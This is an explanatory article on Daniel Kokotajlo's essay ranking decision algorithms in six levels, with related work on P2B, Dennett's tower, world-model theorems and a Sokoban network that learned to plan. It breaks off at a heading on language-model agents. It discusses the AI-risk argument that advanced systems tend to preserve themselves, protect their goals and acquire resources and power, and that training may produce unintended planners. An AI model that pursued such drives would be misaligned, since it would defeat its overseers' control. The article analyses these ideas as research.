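# Kokotajlo's Gradations of Agency: Six Levels from Reflexes to Learned Planning

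## The question the ranking was meant to answer

"Gradations of Agency" is a short essay that sorts ways of making decisions into six levels, from inherited reflexes at the bottom, through learning from reward, imitation and planning, to learning how to think at the top. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, posted it on 23 May 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. The essay ranks families of algorithms, where an algorithm is any procedure that turns what a creature or machine senses into what it does. An insect and a computer program can therefore, in principle, share a level. Kokotajlo claims that each level needs more computation than the one below it and, when it works properly, copes with more kinds of situation.

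Kokotajlo wanted to use the ranking in an argument about AI, though on its own it could be read as comparative psychology. The essay is the fifth of six posts in his sequence *Agency*, which he began on 4 December 2021 in reply to a complaint about the usual case for AI risk.

The usual argument for worrying about AI starts with systems that pursue goals. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources, unless someone explicitly counteracts those tendencies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up a similar list, which also includes acquiring resources. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* argues that a superintelligence would seek time, space, matter and energy whatever its other goals, because these can serve almost any goal. Writers on AI call such aims convergent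 instrumental goals because they are useful for almost any final goal. The worry is that a machine with a harmless-sounding aim could end up competing with people for money and power.

A critic can accept all of this and still ask why anyone should expect AI systems to have goals. Much useful software has none in any interesting sense. It answers a question or drafts a document, and a human decides what to do next. If advanced AI consists of tools like that, the argument about goal-seekers doesn't apply to it. Kokotajlo accepted that the argument had this gap and called his sequence a "pontoon bridge" across it, a modest name, since pontoon bridges are usually temporary.

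He was also arguing against people who think agents are possible but that tools will do the same jobs better and more cheaply, leaving little reason to build agents. Kokotajlo reports that Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave something like this a 20% chance. Eric Drexler's work on AI services implies a much higher figure. Kokotajlo thought such futures were incoherent, or at least very implausible.

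Kokotajlo stated two conclusions in advance. The first is that once people can make human-level AI agents, those agents will beat teams of humans using AI tools in every contest that matters, whether for money, power, knowledge or control of the future. The second is that some plausible training processes will produce agents even when the designers were aiming at something else. (A mesa-optimizer is a trained system that searches for ways to reach a goal, though nobody designed it to.) Competition could push companies to build agents on purpose even if training never produced one by accident, and some companies might get an agent by accident even if they all resolved to build only tools.

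### Planning to plan better

Kokotajlo laid the groundwork with Ramana Kumar, whom he credits with the greatest contribution to these ideas after his own. Kumar and Kokotajlo (2021), in *P₂B*, define planning as using a world model, an internal representation, to predict the consequences of possible actions, and then taking the actions with good predicted consequences. Planning in this sense includes carrying out the plan, whereas in ordinary usage it means only drawing one up. The definition is also very broad, since even a system that runs entirely on rules of thumb counts as a planner if it behaves as though it were calculating consequences, at least in some relevant class of environments.

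Their central claim is that all the familiar convergent instrumental goals are versions of one piece of advice, which is to bring about more or better planning towards your goal. A planner can follow it by getting better data or faster algorithms, by moving to a position where it has better options, or by increasing the number of planners that share its goal. They named the advice P₂B, for "Plan to P₂B Better", and made the definition contain itself to show the feedback.

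They then go through Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists item by item. They treat survival as keeping a planner with your goal in existence, which is easiest to do with the planner that already exists. Keeping your goals unchanged serves the same purpose, since a future self with different goals would no longer plan for yours. Self-improvement, creativity and the efficient use of resources make the existing planner better, and acquiring resources gives it more effective actions to choose from. They also count avoiding "counterfeit utility", where a system corrupts its own measure of success and then scores well on it, as a way of protecting the goal.

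Their example is someone who glances up from a phone while walking through a building. The glance shows the person where the door handle is, so that a moment later, slightly better informed, they can choose when and where to reach. It doesn't itself get them through the door. On this view, looking up from a phone and amassing a fortune are the same sort of act, because both put a future planner in a better position than the present one.

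Kumar and Kokotajlo describe this as passing the buck. A planner that cannot reach its goal by any obvious action hands the problem to something better placed to solve it, usually its own future self. They add that planning is self-correcting, because a planner with a poor world model or too few options can often notice the fault and plan to fix it. They argue that a sensible planner would not go on preparing for ever, because it takes a direct step to the goal whenever it sees one. They do concede a related danger, that systems often take short cuts in their reasoning and so come to want money or power for its own sake. Richard Ngo, another writer on AI risk, had pointed out that training could instil such wants directly, because they are useful in so many environments.

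The authors raise the objection that their claim may be no more than a definition. If "planner" covers anything that acts like a planner, and "better" covers anything that brings the goal closer, then every useful preparatory step counts as improving future planning. They accept this objection. They chose the broad definitions as a foundation for later questions about agency, and they did not think the claim important in its own right. They also agree that the more detailed lists of goals remain useful.

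Some commenters on the post objected to this breadth. One imagined an optimal policy stored as a table that lists the right action for every situation. Such a system does no reasoning and has no planning to improve, yet it would still tend to stay alive and gather power, so those tendencies cannot depend on improving one's planning. Another reader answered that the table counts as a planner under the post's definition, because anything that acts like a planner is one. That reply saves the claim but makes it harder to see what could count against it. A third commenter thought the order of explanation was arbitrary, since one could as easily say that better planning is a means of acquiring resources, because it lets you use resources you couldn't use before.

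These objections don't refute P₂B as a description of what planners do. But P₂B could not show that AI systems will be planners, as is more or less admitted in the reply to the charge of triviality, so the rest of the sequence had to show that.

### Agents as a kind of fire

In the next post Kokotajlo, now writing alone, turned the advice into a definition of an agent. A planner sometimes improves its position, uses the improved position to improve it further, and so on. Fire works in a similar way, taking in heat, fuel and oxygen and giving out more heat, which ignites more fuel. Kokotajlo defines an agent as a loop of this kind, in which a system that senses, learns and plans takes in data, money and power, and the result is a better system of that kind with more of each. He doesn't require every quantity to rise on every cycle. An agent may spend money to get information, or be worse off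 for a while.

Kokotajlo also uses the comparison to explain why some loops matter more than others. Baking soda and vinegar react vigorously and then stop because the reaction needs those particular ingredients, whereas fire can spread through many materials. He thinks a loop with a planner in it is closer to fire, since planning works on many different problems. He admits that the definition does not fully capture what people ordinarily mean by agency, but says he will use the word until somebody objects.

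Some loops gather resources without a planner. A colony of bacteria, for example, turns nutrients into more bacteria, which take up more nutrients. Kokotajlo could either count any self-feeding loop as an agent, which would include bacteria and perhaps fire, or require planning. If he required planning, he had to say where it begins, which was difficult because he had just stretched the term to include bundles of rules of thumb.

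"Gradations of Agency" addresses this indirectly. It places planning among simpler and more complex levels, so that a reader can ask how much of the loop each could sustain. Two weeks later, in *Why agents are powerful*, Kokotajlo (2022) asks directly whether the planner is strictly necessary, and answers "sorta". In many settings, a system that only imitates successful others can behave remarkably like one that plans, but it falls behind where it has no good examples to copy. He considers keeping the strict definition, under which only planners and the levels above them are agents, but prefers to treat the resource-gathering loop as the basic phenomenon and planners as what tends to be at the centre of the big loops. That makes agency a matter of degree, and it makes the theory depend more on the empirical claim that loops containing higher-level algorithms grow faster.

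### Dennett's tower

Kokotajlo says the ranking was inspired by "something Dan Dennett wrote", which Kumar had pointed out to him, but he gives no title. The source is evidently the "Tower of Generate-and-Test", a scheme that the philosopher Daniel Dennett set out in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and again in *Kinds of Minds* (1996). Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, traces the scheme to a 1975 essay in which Dennett argued that whenever anything becomes better adapted, some process of trying out variants and keeping the good ones must be responsible. On successive floors of the tower, this process moves from the species into the individual and then into the individual's head.

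In *Kinds of Minds* (1996), Dennett places Darwinian creatures at the lowest level. Mutation and recombination blindly generate different designs, and the creatures whose designs work badly die. An individual Darwinian creature cannot change its design, but a Skinnerian creature, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, can do so by trying one action after another and repeating whatever brings a reward. This helps only if evolution has already wired the creature to find the right things rewarding, since one with its rewards and punishments reversed would learn behaviour that led to an early death.

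When a creature learns by trial and error, an early error can kill it. Popperian creatures screen their options before acting. This lets our hypotheses "die in our stead", a phrase Dennett takes from the philosopher Karl Popper. To screen options, these creatures need an inner environment that carries information about the outer one. Dennett says this need not be a miniature copy of the world. Pilots can learn from a flight simulator, but they can also learn a good deal from a book. As evidence in animals, he cites experiments from the 1930s and 1940s in which rats explored a maze with no reward in it. When the experimenters later put something the rats valued in the maze, those rats found it much faster than rats new to the maze, because they had already learned the layout.

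Gregorian creatures, at the top, are named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, who observed that a well-designed tool such as a pair of scissors makes its user more capable. The tools that interest Dennett most are words. A creature that adopts words and other "mind tools" from its culture gets better at thinking up and testing possible actions, and so learns to think better about what to think about next. According to Winfield (2007), in the blog post *Walterian Creatures*, *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* has a further floor for science. Winfield proposed another for intelligent robots, so the idea of extending the tower to machines predates 2022.

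Kokotajlo's lower levels closely resemble Dennett's. Level 1 is Darwinian, Level 2 is Skinnerian, and the planners of Level 4 are recognisably Popperian. Unlike Dennett, Kokotajlo gives imitation its own level, below planning, and what Dennett says about borrowed ways of thinking appears only at Level 6. Dennett's purpose was to explain how minds could have come about without a designer, whereas Kokotajlo wanted to know which algorithms would win.

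Dennett put little weight on the boundaries between the floors. He called the structure "outrageously oversimplified" and doubted that the floors matched clear periods in evolutionary history. Godfrey-Smith goes further and questions how far the evidence from animals forms a tower at all. Rats show how hard the boundaries are to draw. If a rat eats a new food and a drug then makes it sick, it will avoid that food after this single bad experience. *Kinds of Minds* uses this as an example of the Popperian filter, but Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, is no longer so sure. The rat's aversion does the job of a model of the world, but it rests on an association with smell that an experimenter can easily exploit, and Dennett now calls it "a cheap substitute". He describes all four creatures as cartoons and places the aversion somewhere between the Skinnerian and the Popperian, which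 is the border where planning starts and the one Kokotajlo needed.

### A hasty piece of work

Kokotajlo had had these ideas for about a year without turning them into rigorous research, and he decided to write them down over a couple of weekends so that they would stop distracting him from his main work. "Gradations of Agency" opens with a warning that he wrote it hastily, for a day on which people had agreed to write blog posts. By then he had also made the sequence a lower priority because others were publishing similar material. He names two such posts, including Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*. He suspected that the view in that post, and in the work of the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, went deeper than his own, but he thought his version might be a useful "stepping-stone" to it.

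Kokotajlo was no more confident in the closing post, dated 6 June 2022. He called the theory "a beta version at best" and said he had offered analogies and intuitions but "nothing like a proof or decisive empirical study", though he still thought it was on the right track. He said he might return with criticisms or a neater statement of the theory, but the sequence still ends with that post.

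## The six levels and where their boundaries lie

Kokotajlo's levels differ mainly in whose experience a creature or machine draws on when it decides what to do. He also describes an unnumbered case below Level 1, only for comparison, in which a procedure does the same thing regardless of its surroundings. He thinks responding to one's surroundings takes more computation but is worthwhile in many more niches.

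An invented example shows how the levels differ. A forager comes ashore on an island where ten unfamiliar kinds of berry grow in equal numbers. One kind is safe, and the other nine make the forager sick. If it ignores its senses and eats whatever is nearest, about nine bites in ten will be bad, and that rate will never improve.

### From reflexes to planning

At Level 1, a creature does what worked for its ancestors. It responds to what it senses in inherited ways, and nothing that happens during its life changes those responses. Kokotajlo's examples are swimming towards warmth, and running from red things and towards green ones. A forager that inherits a taste for green berries will eat safely if the safe kind is green, but will keep avoiding the safe kind if it is red. Choosing takes almost no effort at this level because the forager's taste was already selected when earlier foragers with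 other tastes died.

At Level 2, an agent does what has worked for it before. This typically takes a memory and a special input for reward and punishment, so that its responses can change. Kokotajlo's creature starts by reacting at random, and learns to run from red things because running towards them went badly. The forager can now try one kind of berry after another without repeating a kind that made it sick. The safe kind is equally likely to come anywhere in the order, so the forager takes between zero and nine bad bites, with an average of 4.5. A forager that picked at random and remembered nothing would average nine bad bites before its first good one, and would then have to start again.

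Level 3 is doing what worked for others like you in similar situations. The creature remembers what it has seen others do and how things turned out for them. On the island, it can watch a healthy forager eat the safe berry and do the same, without trying any bad ones first. It must also judge how similar the two situations are and how similar the other creature is to itself. Many birds eat berries that poison people, so a castaway who copies a thriving bird may die. Level 3 also doesn't help the first forager to reach the island, who has nobody to copy.

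A Level 4 creature imagines various plans and does what worked in its imagination. Kokotajlo says this requires a "gearsy" world model, one that represents how things work in enough detail to predict the results of an action the creature has never seen anyone take. If only one of ten kinds of plant is safe, a forager that knows which plant families are poisonous might recognise the other nine and, even alone, eat the safe one on its first try. With a bad world model, it could do worse than a forager tasting at random, because it might leave the safe kind until last.

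Kokotajlo leaves readers to work out why planning is more powerful than imitation. The reason is probably that a planner can cope when there is nobody to copy, and can find something better than what everybody else is doing. But planning takes more computation. If the forager can visit any of ten patches each day, it has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 routes to consider when planning three days ahead, and 10,000 when planning four.

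### Learning how to think

Any planner has to decide how many actions to consider, which ones, and how long to spend imagining each. Kokotajlo assumes that up to Level 4 the answers are built in. At Level 5 they can vary with the situation, and the creature learns them from experience, by thinking in ways that seem to have worked before. A forager whose best routes have nearly always used the three closest patches can stop considering the other seven, which leaves 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 routes to imagine instead of 1,000. But it won't think of going to a distant patch if the best food is now there, and it needed a lot of slow planning to acquire the habit.

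A Level 6 agent gets such habits from other sources. The forager might copy the three-patch rule from an experienced neighbour. It might also work out in advance that food from a distant patch can never be worth the walk, and adopt the rule without wasting a day. A way of thinking is harder to copy than an action, at least in that nobody can see it, so the neighbour would probably have to explain the rule.

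*Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency* goes further and more or less equates agency with this ability to improve one's own thinking. It describes agency as a collection of "meta-heuristics", rules of thumb for training new rules of thumb, including better rules for the training itself. A forager that planned well but could never change how it planned would not be an agent by that standard, but it would be one under Kokotajlo's stricter definition. The post also suggests that people can't improve themselves in this way without limit because working memory has a fixed size and we cannot alter the more basic features of our minds.

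Levels 5 and 6 repeat the earlier levels, except that the creature chooses a way of thinking instead of an action. It can draw on the same sources of evidence.

| Source of evidence | Choosing an action | Choosing a way of thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestors | Level 1 | Built in, as Kokotajlo assumes up to Level 4 |
| Own experience | Level 2 | Level 5 |
| Others' experience | Level 3 | Level 6 |
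| Imagination | Level 4 | Level 6 |

The levels in a table like this don't necessarily form a single sequence. For example, an animal that could neither imitate nor plan might still learn from reward how quickly to give up on a failing habit. It would then be learning a way of thinking from experience, as at Level 5. The definitions don't settle which level the animal belongs to. Kokotajlo said he wasn't claiming that this was the best way to divide up algorithms, or that nothing lay above Level 6.

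AI researchers commonly use a different order. *AI Agents*, a 2025 overview of the field, begins with simple reflex agents, which follow predefined rules about what they currently perceive. Next come reflex agents with an internal model of the world, then agents that compare ways of reaching a goal, and learning is treated as a further advance. Kokotajlo puts learning at Level 2. The orders can differ because a programmer can write the rules of chess into a machine, which can then plan its moves without having learned anything, whereas animals have to get their world models some other way. The reflex agent with an internal model has something like a world model but still acts on fixed rules. It would belong at Kokotajlo's Level 1, because a planner has to use its model to compare actions.

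The boundary between Levels 1 and 2 is also unclear for machines, because the training that shapes a program's responses could count as part of its ancestry or as part of its life.

### Brushing your teeth

Kokotajlo does not expect anything to use its most demanding method all the time. His example is brushing your teeth. The first few times, you may have to think about it and imagine what will happen. You soon learn a simple routine, which you then start whenever you recognize the tooth-brushing situation, while the imitating and planning parts of your brain are idle or occupied with something else.

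An agent needs some way to decide when to switch to a process that needs less computation, and which one to use. Kokotajlo thinks this decision is itself difficult and that a learned procedure for making it will work better than a built-in one, which is his main reason for thinking Level 5 is important.

A level therefore describes the most a system can do, and a single action is poor evidence of which level a system has reached. Someone brushing their teeth out of habit looks much like a Level 2 creature repeating what brought a reward. If the tap runs dry, though, the person can go back to planning, while the Level 2 creature can only use trial and error.

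### "And" or "or"

In the only exchange in the essay's comments, a reader put most humans at Levels 4 to 5, AlphaZero at Level 5, and GPT-3 at Level 4 "with the right prompting". AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Kokotajlo replied only about humans, saying he would put them at Level 6, though most of their thinking happens at lower levels.

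The reader answered that some humans are at Level 6 some of the time, but that learning ways of thinking from imagined experience seems very hard for many people. Kokotajlo agreed about imagined experience but said that we learn ways of thinking by imitation "all the time", and gave an example of doing both. He learns by imitation when he reads about expected utility maximisation, the rule of weighting each outcome's value by its probability, and starts to use it on a few occasions. Later he reads about "Pascal's mugging", a puzzle in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff dominates the calculation. He then learns from imagined experience by imagining how the rule would behave in various hypothetical cases, coming up with some arguments of his own, and deciding to keep the rule with modifications.

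The reader then realized that Kokotajlo had meant either kind of learning was enough for Level 6, while the reader had taken it to require both. The reader would have put the two kinds at separate levels, with learning from imagined experience at Level 7 because it seems much harder. Kokotajlo agreed that Level 6 should be split. He was right, because the two kinds of learning differ as much as Levels 3 and 4, which he had already separated.

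The split also clarifies how far Kokotajlo disagrees with Dennett. Both place borrowed ways of thinking above planning, and they differ only on copying actions, which Kokotajlo places below planning. He reasons that an imitator can only use its memories to check whether someone like it was in a similar situation and whether what they did worked. A planner can evaluate any action it can imagine, including one it saw someone else take, so Level 4 contains Level 3 as a special case.

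That is a good argument that planning is more general, but it doesn't show that imitation is easier or has to come first. A solitary animal might predict the results of its own movements very well but be unable to recognise that another animal's movements correspond to its own.

### What happens inside, and what it looks like from outside

These definitions all classify a system by what happens inside it. A system is at Level 4 if it imagines outcomes and compares them, even if it does so badly. P₂B, however, classifies systems partly by their behaviour. So if the forager had inherited rules covering every combination of season, weather and hunger it would ever meet, it would be at Level 1 in the ranking but a planner according to P₂B.

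Kumar and Kokotajlo said they were gesturing at a vague cluster of algorithms with one central example, and that they saw no need yet to examine its boundaries. Their intuition was that when rules of thumb replace calculation, the system tends to behave like a planner in a narrower range of environments.

Carlsmith handles the problem better. He too declines to specify an algorithm, but he asks that the system's internal process be close enough to real planning "to justify similar predictions". Planning a trip to New York passes this test, and pulling your hand off a hot stove fails it. On the island, the result depends on what we want to predict. The list of rules might be close enough to predict what the forager will eat tomorrow, but not what it will do after a storm has destroyed all ten patches. Carlsmith does not assume that a planner plans all the time, keeps learning, or is easy to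 recognize as a planner. He can imagine a system like GPT-3 doing something like planning as it produces text, without the text directly revealing it.

The extreme case is the complete table of right actions that a commenter raised against P₂B. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* points out that a table with enough entries needs a longer program than one that computes the answers. Even the best compression leaves a table that grows with the number of entries. If the forager's choice depended on 20 yes-or-no facts about its surroundings, the table would need 1,048,576 entries, and with 30 facts, more than a billion. Looking up an answer is quick, so a table saves computation each time but needs enormous storage. Evolution or an engineer is therefore unlikely to produce a complete table, although the possibility of one remains a fair objection to defining planning by behaviour.

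Behaviour can still reveal something about the inside. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered an agent in a simple environment that it can observe completely. Each action there has a fixed probability P of leading from one state to another, and a world model is a good estimate of these probabilities. The agent accepts goals that consist of up to n sub-goals in sequence. For each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ measures how far it falls short. They proved that its choices alone are then enough to recover every P, with an error of at most

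√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which it pursues. A competent agent chooses the one it is more likely to achieve, so enough of these choices can be used to estimate the probabilities. If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect, the error is at most 0.1 for sequences of 51 sub-goals and 0.05 for sequences of 201. For three sub-goals the formula allows an error of 0.5, so the forager's skill at three-day routes would show almost nothing about its world model. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, the method worked well even for agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

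Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no world model. Picking the right berry is such a task, so an inherited taste can be enough for it.

However, the theorem does not tell us which algorithm produces the agent's behaviour. It applies to any sufficiently competent system, however it works, and so would apply even to a gigantic lookup table. The paper explicitly claims to show that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. A sufficiently versatile imitator would contain a world model and still be at Level 3.

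### What Kokotajlo conjectured

The essay ends with a graph and some conjectures about the levels. In the last post of the sequence, Kokotajlo used them to make a claim about what happens when people, or any selection process, look for ever more capable systems. He imagined a dial for how fast a system learns, how high it scores, and how large and diverse a range of environments it can do this in. As you turn the dial up, he wrote, "you ascend the hierarchy until you get agents". He thought you could still get a powerful non-agent, but only by "doing something clever and costly", such as selecting against agency.

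Kokotajlo also claimed, more exactly, that for a sufficiently large x, the most powerful and general algorithm with complexity x and computation x is an agent. This goes beyond saying that higher levels cope with more situations, because it compares algorithms with the same complexity and computation. The growth of lookup tables somewhat supports this claim, since a fixed limit on both soon rules out listing every answer. But Kokotajlo doesn't say how large x has to be, and when x is small a reflex may well beat a planner. The dial also combines performance, breadth and learning, which don't always go together. On an island where the safe berry is green, the forager with the inherited taste for green gets a perfect score without learning anything, so whether a planner beats it depends on how much breadth and learning count.

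The conjecture also depends on how Kokotajlo defines a planner. If anything that behaves enough like a planner counts as one, then a system that achieves difficult goals in many environments is a planner almost by definition, and the conjecture predicts very little about how it works. The conjecture can predict what a training process will build only if it means that the winning system actually imagines outcomes and compares them.

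## Does the order hold in animals and in AI systems?

Kokotajlo claims that the levels form a single ascending order and that selecting for performance across varied environments pushes systems up this order until they plan. Even if the levels don't form a single order, systems might still arrive at planning by different routes.

### A tower that turns into a network

Godfrey-Smith tests Dennett's tower by asking whether every animal with a later ability also has the earlier ones. If so, the abilities are nested and there is something like a tower, even though evolution branches. Using a 2013 review of learning in invertebrates, he finds nesting near the bottom. He also adds a floor for learning that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food. Neither Dennett nor Kokotajlo has this floor. An animal could learn this way without noticing whether its actions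 turn out well or badly.

A nematode worm with 302 neurons can learn which events go together. So can spiders and wasps, but the review has no reports of either learning by trial and error, as bees, crabs and crickets do. On this evidence, every animal that learns by trial and error also learns which events go together, but many animals do only the latter. Godfrey-Smith suspects that trial and error is harder to evolve because the animal has to register the results of its actions and adjust its later behavior. He is cautious about the gaps because an experimenter may have used the wrong stimulus, and negative results are harder to publish.

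He thinks the nesting probably stops after trial and error. He draws imitation, mental maps, abstraction, causal reasoning and planning as a network of paths that divide and sometimes rejoin. Bees have gone far along several of these paths, though they may have no real notion of cause. After learning to choose the larger of two objects, they pick the larger of a new pair, even if the smaller one looks more like the one previously rewarded. Honeybees also find their way home after disruptions that would defeat methods simpler than a map, and bees show a form of imitation. Stingrays and red-footed tortoises can imitate too, though neither is very social. The last common ancestor of stingrays and mammals lived at least 450 million years ago, so imitation has almost certainly evolved more than once.

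Godfrey-Smith illustrates what a notion of cause adds with an example in which the wind shakes a branch and fruit falls. An animal that learns associations will expect fruit when it next feels the wind. One that reasons about causes may realise that it could shake the branch itself. In 2014 the psychologist Alex Taylor and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows, which are known for using tools, a puzzle box that posed the same sort of problem. A causal reasoner with the crows' experience of the box should have realised that a new action would also produce food. Two-year-old children worked out the new action. The crows readily repeated actions that had brought a reward but did not work out the new one.

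These cases are awkward for a single order, but they don't refute Kokotajlo's. A tortoise that imitates but can't plan fits his levels. An animal that plans but can't imitate would count against the order, and Godfrey-Smith has no clear example of one. He regards people as the only certain planners in the demanding sense, with some mammals and birds as possible planners, and people are also excellent imitators. With so few known planners, evidence from animals can hardly settle whether imitation has to come before planning.

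Imitation may also not deserve its own level. According to Godfrey-Smith, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks much social learning is ordinary associative learning in a social setting, perhaps with extra attention to what others do. If she is right, some Level 3 animals use the same algorithm as Level 2 animals on different input.

### Imitators and the learners they depend on

Kokotajlo calls each level "more powerful" than the one below. Godfrey-Smith describes a 1989 model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers which shows that this phrase can mean two things.

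To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose that eating the safe berry for a season earns a forager 10 points, and that finding it by trial and error subtracts 4. A learner therefore always scores 6. An imitator loses no points and copies a randomly chosen forager from the season before. The safe berry changes in one season out of five, and an out-of-date choice earns nothing.

Let p be the share of imitators and q the chance that an imitator chooses correctly. It does so if the berry hasn't changed and the forager it copied was right. That forager was either a learner, who is always right, or another imitator, who is right with probability q. So

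q = 0.8 × [(1 − p) + pq], which gives q = 0.8(1 − p) / (1 − 0.8p).

| Share of imitators | Chance an imitator is right | Imitator's average score | Learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 80% | 8.0 | 6 |
| 50% | 67% | 6.7 | 6 |
| 62.5% | 60% | 6.0 | 6 |
| 90% | 29% | 2.9 | 6 |

The first imitator does better than everyone around it, so imitation spreads. As it spreads, imitators increasingly copy other imitators whose information is old, and their scores fall. The population settles at 62.5% imitators, where imitators and non-imitators both score 6. Everyone also scored 6 before there were any imitators, so imitation has not raised the average score.

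If "more powerful" means able to beat the competition, Level 3 is more powerful than Level 2 in this example only while imitators make up less than 62.5% of the population. If it means that creatures at that level end up better off, Level 3 isn't more powerful in this model. Kokotajlo mainly cares about who wins, so the first meaning suits his argument better. But it makes an algorithm's power depend on what everyone else is doing, which a fixed ranking can't account for.

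Kokotajlo could reasonably reply that foragers can combine copying with learning for themselves. The imitators in the model copy blindly, whereas a Level 3 creature copies those who did well, but copying more selectively isn't enough to change the result. As long as some foragers only ever learn for themselves and score 6, any imitators that coexist with them at equilibrium must also score 6. Suppose instead that every forager copies first and tries other berries only if the copied one makes it sick. Everyone then knows the safe berry by the end of each season, so copying works four times out of five, and the average score is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2, ignoring the extra bad bite. Kokotajlo expected advanced creatures to switch between levels in roughly this way. His claim therefore holds up better for creatures that keep their lower-level methods than for pure imitators.

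### Several scales instead of one

Another response is to stop looking for a single order. The philosopher Leonard Dung has proposed giving each system a profile of its goal-directedness, autonomy, direct effect on the world, long-term planning and ability to act for reasons. A chess program would score high on planning within the game and low on almost everything else. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, likewise treat agency as something to measure separately from intelligence, so a very capable system could in principle have little agency. Kokotajlo's levels combine the two, since a higher level is supposed to be both more agent-like and more capable.

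Kokotajlo claimed only a "loose hierarchy" and never said that evolution had to produce the levels in order, which is a fair answer to most of the objections from animals. It answers objections less well when applied to his later claim that a system ascends the hierarchy as you turn up the demand for performance. If the levels form a network, a system could keep improving along one path, by making better maps or copying better models, without ever reaching planning. This is an empirical question, which AI researchers can study more directly than biologists because they can train a system and then look inside it.

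### What general competence requires

One test of the order is whether broad competence requires a world model, as planning does. As the last section explained, Richens and colleagues proved that, at least in simple environments, an agent that reliably achieves goals with many steps must have a world model.

An agent's choices can reveal its world model. Suppose an agent can try to cross a slippery log, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.7. An observer who doesn't know this probability has the agent bet, before it makes ten attempts, on either at most r successes or more than r. If r is 6, "more than 6" is the better bet, with a 65% chance of winning. If r is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a 62% chance. A perfect agent will therefore switch its bet between r = 6 and r = 7, and from this the observer can work out that the probability of success lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. More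 attempts would narrow the range.

Richens and colleagues take this as an answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued that intelligent behaviour can emerge without internal representations because the world is its own best model. They also suggest an evolutionary reading, the closest thing to support in animals for Kokotajlo's second claim. If an animal must get multi-step tasks right without repeated attempts, perhaps because failure would kill it, it has to carry an accurate model of its surroundings. On this view, natural selection could produce world models without any special pressure from social life or uncertain food supplies. But under the theorem a competent agent can still be ignorant of rare events, and the original proof covered only agents that see everything relevant and never choose at random.

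Cifuentes (2026) removes some of those restrictions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, which extends the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. Randomness makes the recovered model less accurate, but the agent still needs a world model. For a perfect agent given sequences of 201 sub-goals, the possible error for an event with probability 0.5 rises from 0.05 to about 0.07. Cifuentes also shows that the agent can be less general than the original theorem assumed.

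Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, are more sceptical about the competence that the theorem assumes. They proved that an imperfect agent that chooses only by its goal and present situation will exceed any fixed limit on its failure rate once the goals are long enough. For example, an agent 99% as likely as the best possible one to complete each step would be only about 37% as likely to complete 100 in a row. This doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, who fix the length of the goals in advance, but it suggests that real agents will be good at some things and bad at others.

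Lu and colleagues therefore measure what an agent knows about one kind of event at a time. If the agent perfectly handles goals that depend on that event, sequences of 51 sub-goals are enough to determine its estimate of the event's probability to within about 0.01, compared with 0.1 under the original bound. Their method checks the estimate against the true probability, so someone must already know the true value. They point out that success often depends on a few critical steps, such as logging in to a website. An agent could model those steps accurately and be quite wrong about everything else. Assigning it a single level would then be misleading, because it might have a model it can use for planning only in some situations.

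None of these theorems shows that an agent uses its world model to plan. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes more generally between the information a system has and the computation it performs. Finding out whether an agent plans requires examining its computation.

### A puzzle player that learned to plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied the internal workings of a neural network that plays Sokoban. In the version they used, the player moves around an eight-by-eight grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. The network learned to play through 250 million moves of reinforcement learning, in which rewards strengthen the behaviour that led to them. Its designers gave it no world model or planning procedure,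 but they let it run its internal computation three times before each move.

The researchers guessed that a planner would track, for each square, the direction from which it would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. They trained simple classifiers to read these predictions from the network's internal activity. These classifiers did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the network was already representing its future moves. Over successive rounds of computation, these representations joined into routes, growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. Sometimes the network began a route that wouldn't work and replaced it with a longer one.

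A network might represent its future moves without using the representation to choose them. To test this, Bush and colleagues built 200 puzzles with both a short and a long way for the player to reach the boxes, and altered the network's internal activity so that it represented the long way. The network took the long way and still solved the puzzle in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which of three layers they altered. Random alterations of similar size achieved this in 28% to 34% of attempts. In another 200 puzzles, they tried to make the network push a box along a longer route and succeeded in 56% to 81% of attempts, compared with 4% to 32% for random alterations.

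They also made the network stand still for five moves at the start. Its internal plans improved during the wait, and it solved some puzzles that it otherwise failed. This benefit appeared in training at about the same time as the representations of future moves. A companion study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), examines the planning mechanism in more detail, down to the small filters the network uses to process the grid.

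This is strong evidence that selecting for performance can produce a planner that nobody designed, which is half of what Kokotajlo claimed. The planner is also Level 4 in his demanding sense, because the researchers identified it by its internal workings and not just by its success. But players who don't look ahead do badly in Sokoban, and the network's layout matches the grid square for square. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. Kokotajlo's claim about large and diverse ranges of environments goes well beyond one puzzle.

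### Where language-model agents fit

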